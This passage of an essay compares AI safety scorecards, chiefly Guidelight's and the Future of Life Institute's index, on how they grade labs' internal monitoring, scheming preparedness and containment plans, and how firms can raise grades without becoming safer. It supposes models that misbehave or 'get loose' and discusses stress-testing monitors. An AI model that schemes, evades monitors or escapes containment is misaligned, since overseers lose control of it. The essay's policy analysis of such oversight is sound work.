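An earlier scorecard, AI Lab Watch, had a separate category for scheming. The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman stopped running it in September 2025, before companies had disclosed much about their monitoring, so its grades are now mainly of historical interest. But the separate category was a good idea because it let readers see whether a company had prepared for scheming, apart from its work on misuse or its support for outside research.

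### Why the grades differ

The two current scorecards both put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, with Google next. They rank Meta and xAI in opposite orders, but Guidelight's scores for those two differ by only one point out of 30.

The two scorecards' letter grades are not comparable. Guidelight's C+ represents half of the available points, while Anthropic's C+ from the institute represents about 62%. The institute also stopped collecting evidence before the Hugging Face break-in, and before OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alerts and Anthropic's figures on monitoring coverage came out. All three were public by the time Guidelight published its grades.

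On containment plans, OpenAI scored 3 and Anthropic reportedly scored 0, even though Anthropic had just published a 186-page risk report. Guidelight was grading how well a company explained what it would do in the hours after a model got loose, such as which systems it would shut down, who would decide and whom it would warn. A company can describe its monitoring at length without explaining any of this.

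OpenAI reportedly earned its score of 3 largely through past conduct. Conduct is harder to fake than a document, and OpenAI had paused training and other work that summer. But a company can earn such credit only after something has gone wrong, and OpenAI staff had also investigated and dismissed an alert two weeks before that summer's break-in. If conduct counts, Anthropic arguably deserved some credit for stopping all its cybersecurity tests on the day it began searching them for incidents.

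The tied scores of 2.50 don't show this difference. If Anthropic did score 0 for containment, it must have averaged 3.0 on the other five practices (15 points in total), while OpenAI would have averaged 2.4 (12 points). Readers might reasonably prefer Anthropic's profile if they care most about noticing misbehavior, or OpenAI's if they care most about the response.

Grades also get distorted as people repeat them. Digital Matters found that widely repeated accounts had presented the containment scores as the overall result, which put Anthropic near the bottom when it had actually tied for first. Even a rater's own summary can be imprecise. The institute wrote that no company exceeded a C- in existential safety, but the highest grade in its table is a D+.

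### Missing evidence

Guidelight's scale defines a 0 as "not implemented". But Guidelight looked only at public material, which could show at most that a company had published nothing about a practice. Digital Matters notes that Guidelight acknowledged this limit. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions*, an evidence sheet from November 2025, uses more careful wording: "No public control plan found." Still, the institute's reviewers had to turn that phrase into a grade, and they could not have distinguished a company with an excellent secret plan from one with no plan.

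Raters have good reason to give no credit without evidence. They can't grade safeguards they have never seen, and if they gave silent companies the benefit of the doubt, companies with poor defenses would do best to say nothing. The rule is also the same for every company, and raters can apply it without inside contacts. It pressures companies to publish, and a company with a working safeguard can usually disclose something about it without helping attackers.

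Digital Matters also compares AI companies with ordinary technology suppliers. Hosting and payment companies must meet incident-response requirements with fixed deadlines and annual tests, and an AI company that has published no containment plan falls short of what its own customers expect from such suppliers. But the comparison is a stronger argument for requiring a plan than for publishing one. A hosting company typically shows the details to its auditors and some customers, and a public scorecard that applied Guidelight's rule to hosting companies might also give many of them a 0.

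The argument against the rule is that a reader of the grade can't tell whether the rater concluded "no" or "we don't know." In the earlier invented example, a lab's refusal to publish its monitors' catch rate lowered the chance that it was prepared from 30% to 24%. Scoring the lab 0 treats the same refusal as proof that it was unprepared.

The rule also gives some credit to a company that publishes an untested plan, but none to a company that has rehearsed its plan every month and kept it private.

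Much of this disagreement comes from using one number for two purposes. Giving a 0 to a company that publishes nothing is a sensible way to push it to publish, because anything higher would reward silence. But the 0 is a poor estimate of what the company has done, so an investor or regulator who wants that estimate should not take it from a scorecard designed to apply pressure.

### Raising a grade without becoming safer

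The easiest way for a company to improve its grade is to write the missing document. If Anthropic published a containment plan that Guidelight scored at 3, its average would rise from 2.5 to 3.0 and it would have the highest average alone. Writing the plan might do some good, since staff would have to agree on who decides what. But the grade would rise by the same amount even if no one had rehearsed the plan or could carry it out.

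Meta's rise from sixth to fourth place in the institute's index is hard to interpret for this reason. The institute credits Meta with a more detailed safety framework and with rewards for people who report flaws related to catastrophic risks. Both are welcome, but a reader can't infer from them whether Meta would notice one of its own agents misbehaving. Meta still got an F in existential safety.

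In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) gave no company more than a D in existential safety and found that company leaders' talk of existential risk had not yet produced credible internal monitoring. By the following summer, Anthropic and OpenAI had reached a D+ and had published more about their monitoring. Because monitoring has no separate grade, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better defenses, better descriptions of them, or other changes within existential safety.

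A company can also answer surveys favorably. The five companies that answered the institute's 2026 survey hold the top five places in its index, possibly because well-prepared companies are more willing to answer. But answering the survey is also one of the index's 37 indicators. With equal weights, full marks for it would add about 0.07 points to a company's overall score, seven times the gap between Z.ai, which answered, and Alibaba Cloud, which didn't.

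A company's survey answers can also matter. In the November 2025 evidence sheet, the institute recorded that one company had no formal or public plan but "has demonstrated internal monitoring readiness", apparently based on its survey response. It takes a test or an inspection to demonstrate readiness that a company has only asserted in a survey. Only three of the 34 questions in the 2026 survey concern internal deployment, so a company has little opportunity to contradict itself on the subject.

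Companies can also adopt a rater's vocabulary. The clearest example of how this could raise their scores comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (July 2025), which scored companies on whether they had set a "risk tolerance", meaning how much risk they would accept. xAI got 57%, mainly because its document expressed a tolerance partly in numbers, while Anthropic got 7%. All five companies scored 0% for how they had arrived at a tolerance, so xAI got credit for a number it hadn't adequately justified.

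This had a large effect on the total because risk tolerance made up 35% of the sheet's score. xAI finished ahead of Anthropic, 31% to 26%, but its total would have been about 14% if it had scored only 7% for risk tolerance.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) gave xAI 75% for naming someone responsible for each major risk, when no other company scored above 25%. But it gave xAI only 10% for explaining how it would decide whether to go ahead with a model. A year later, the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. These scores don't show that xAI wrote its framework to please graders, but a company that wanted to please them could have written a similar one.

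Companies can earn credit even more easily by signing things. Half of the ten indicators for information sharing concern whether a company has joined a voluntary scheme, endorsed a statement or answered the institute's survey. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all get their best grades in this domain. Some of these steps, such as signing the EU's Code of Practice, commit a company to real work. But endorsing a statement about superintelligence takes little effort and doesn't affect whether anyone reads the alerts.

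Finally, a company could time its announcements. The institute publishes about twice a year. A company that guessed when the institute would stop collecting evidence could announce a strict policy the week before and relax it the month after. The relaxed policy might not affect the company's grade for half a year.

Experienced reviewers can detect some of this. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* gave xAI an overall score of 1.23. A year later its score had fallen to 0.65, even though xAI had published a fuller framework in the meantime. Z.ai got an F in existential safety despite telling the institute that it analyzed all internal use of its models. The institute warned in 2026 that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice."

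But a system that relies on reviewers' judgment is harder for readers to check. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential. If three reviewers gave a company a B and four gave it an F, the average would be 1.29, almost the same as the 1.3 it would get if all seven gave it a D+. Readers who see only the average would have trouble telling whether the reviewers sharply disagreed or were unanimous.

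For the same reason, small differences between letter grades mean little. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is 0.02 short of a C+. If all reviewers and domains counted equally, three reviewers could have closed that gap by each raising one domain grade by one step, such as from a B- to a B.

### The raters' own interests

The Future of Life Institute both grades AI companies and campaigns on AI policy. Mexico Business News' *Major AI Labs Fall Short of Emerging Global Safety Standards* (2025) quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, complaining that American AI companies are "less regulated than restaurants" and lobby against binding standards. The institute's advocacy affects what it measures. One indicator is whether a company endorsed the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, which the institute organized, and another is the company's position on AI safety regulation. A company with excellent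 monitors could still lose marks on both indicators.

The institute's past donors include Elon Musk, who founded xAI, and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. xAI received an F, so there is no sign that Musk's funding led the institute to grade it leniently.

Several of the seven reviewers also have public positions on these questions. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, the advocacy group that publicly rejected OpenAI's reading of its own cybersecurity rule. David Krueger initiated a prominent public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Yi Zeng is the founding dean of a safety institute in Beijing and reviews Chinese companies along with their American rivals. Experts in this field often have such ties, and averaging seven reviewers' scores limits the influence of any one of them, since a reviewer who marked a company down by a full grade point would lower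 its average by 0.14.

Guidelight's chief scientist, Steven Adler, formerly worked on safety at OpenAI. That experience probably helps him judge which practices matter, but a reader might suspect him of favoring OpenAI or holding a grudge against it. The joint first place fits neither suspicion especially well. In April 2025, Adler argued in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, that companies should monitor their internal use of AI, and that minimum safety practices would work better than hoping for a "race to the top". Guidelight is therefore grading companies partly on whether they do what its chief scientist had already recommended. This doesn't make the recommendation wrong, but a company that controlled its agents another way might get less credit than it deserved.

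A rater that thinks the whole industry is reckless will tend to mark every company down. This bias affects the absolute grades more than the ranking, so "Anthropic does better than Mistral" is a safer conclusion from the institute's index than "Anthropic deserves a C+". The ranking is less reliable where it depends on an indicator that reflects the rater's politics.

### What a better scorecard would look like

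The most useful change would be to score disclosure and verified practice separately. The institute came close to doing this in July 2025. That month's edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025) had one row for a company's stated control plans and another for the safeguards it had implemented. For Meta, both rows were empty. A modern version for internal monitoring might begin like this:

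| Company | What it has published | What outsiders have checked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Coverage by type of activity (August 2026) | METR found weaknesses in March, and Anthropic acted on some |
| OpenAI | A statement that it monitors all internal uses involving tools (November 2026) | METR has stress-tested its monitors, according to OpenAI |
| xAI | No plan found (June 2026) | Unknown |

A company could improve its entry in the middle column by publishing more, but improving the right-hand column would require giving an outsider access. Marking xAI "unknown" also avoids treating its silence as evidence about its systems. Raters can still keep up the pressure by giving it a low mark for disclosure.

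Raters should also say how confident they are, and a range would often do this better than a letter. Suppose that Guidelight's zeros all reflect silence, so the true score for each of those practices could be anything from 0 to 5. If containment was Anthropic's only 0, its average would be between 2.5 and 3.3. Meta's 4 points across six practices mean that at least two of its scores were 0, if the scores are whole numbers. With exactly two zeros, its average would be between 0.67 and 2.33, and the top of that range is not far below the leaders' published grade. xAI's 5 points mean that it has at least one 0, and with exactly one, its average would be between 0.83 and 1.67. More zeros would widen either range. Guidelight's evidence doesn't settle whether Meta or xAI has better defenses, although xAI has the higher letter grade. Silence is still a mildly bad sign, so a rater shouldn't assume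 the middle of each range.

Each entry also needs an expiry date. The evidence behind the institute's summer grades was six months old by December, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both changed their models and monitoring in that time. A rater could mark an entry as out of date after six months, or sooner if the company starts using a much stronger model internally. An expired entry should revert to "unknown" so that a company doesn't keep getting credit for an old inspection.

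Raters also need to make sure that companies don't lose points by reporting their own failures. The institute has indicators for major safety incidents in one domain and for reporting serious incidents in another. With equal weights, a company that lost one grade point on the first indicator and gained one on the second would lose 0.002 points overall. A company that hid the same incident would lose nothing unless someone found out.

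A simple correction would be to waive the penalty for an incident if the company reported it promptly and completely, but keep the penalty if a victim or a leak revealed it. A rater would still want to mark down a company that reported the same failure three times without fixing it. Credit for reporting should also depend on including details the company would have preferred to leave out, such as warnings its staff had missed. Otherwise, companies would soon learn to earn credit by announcing trivial incidents.
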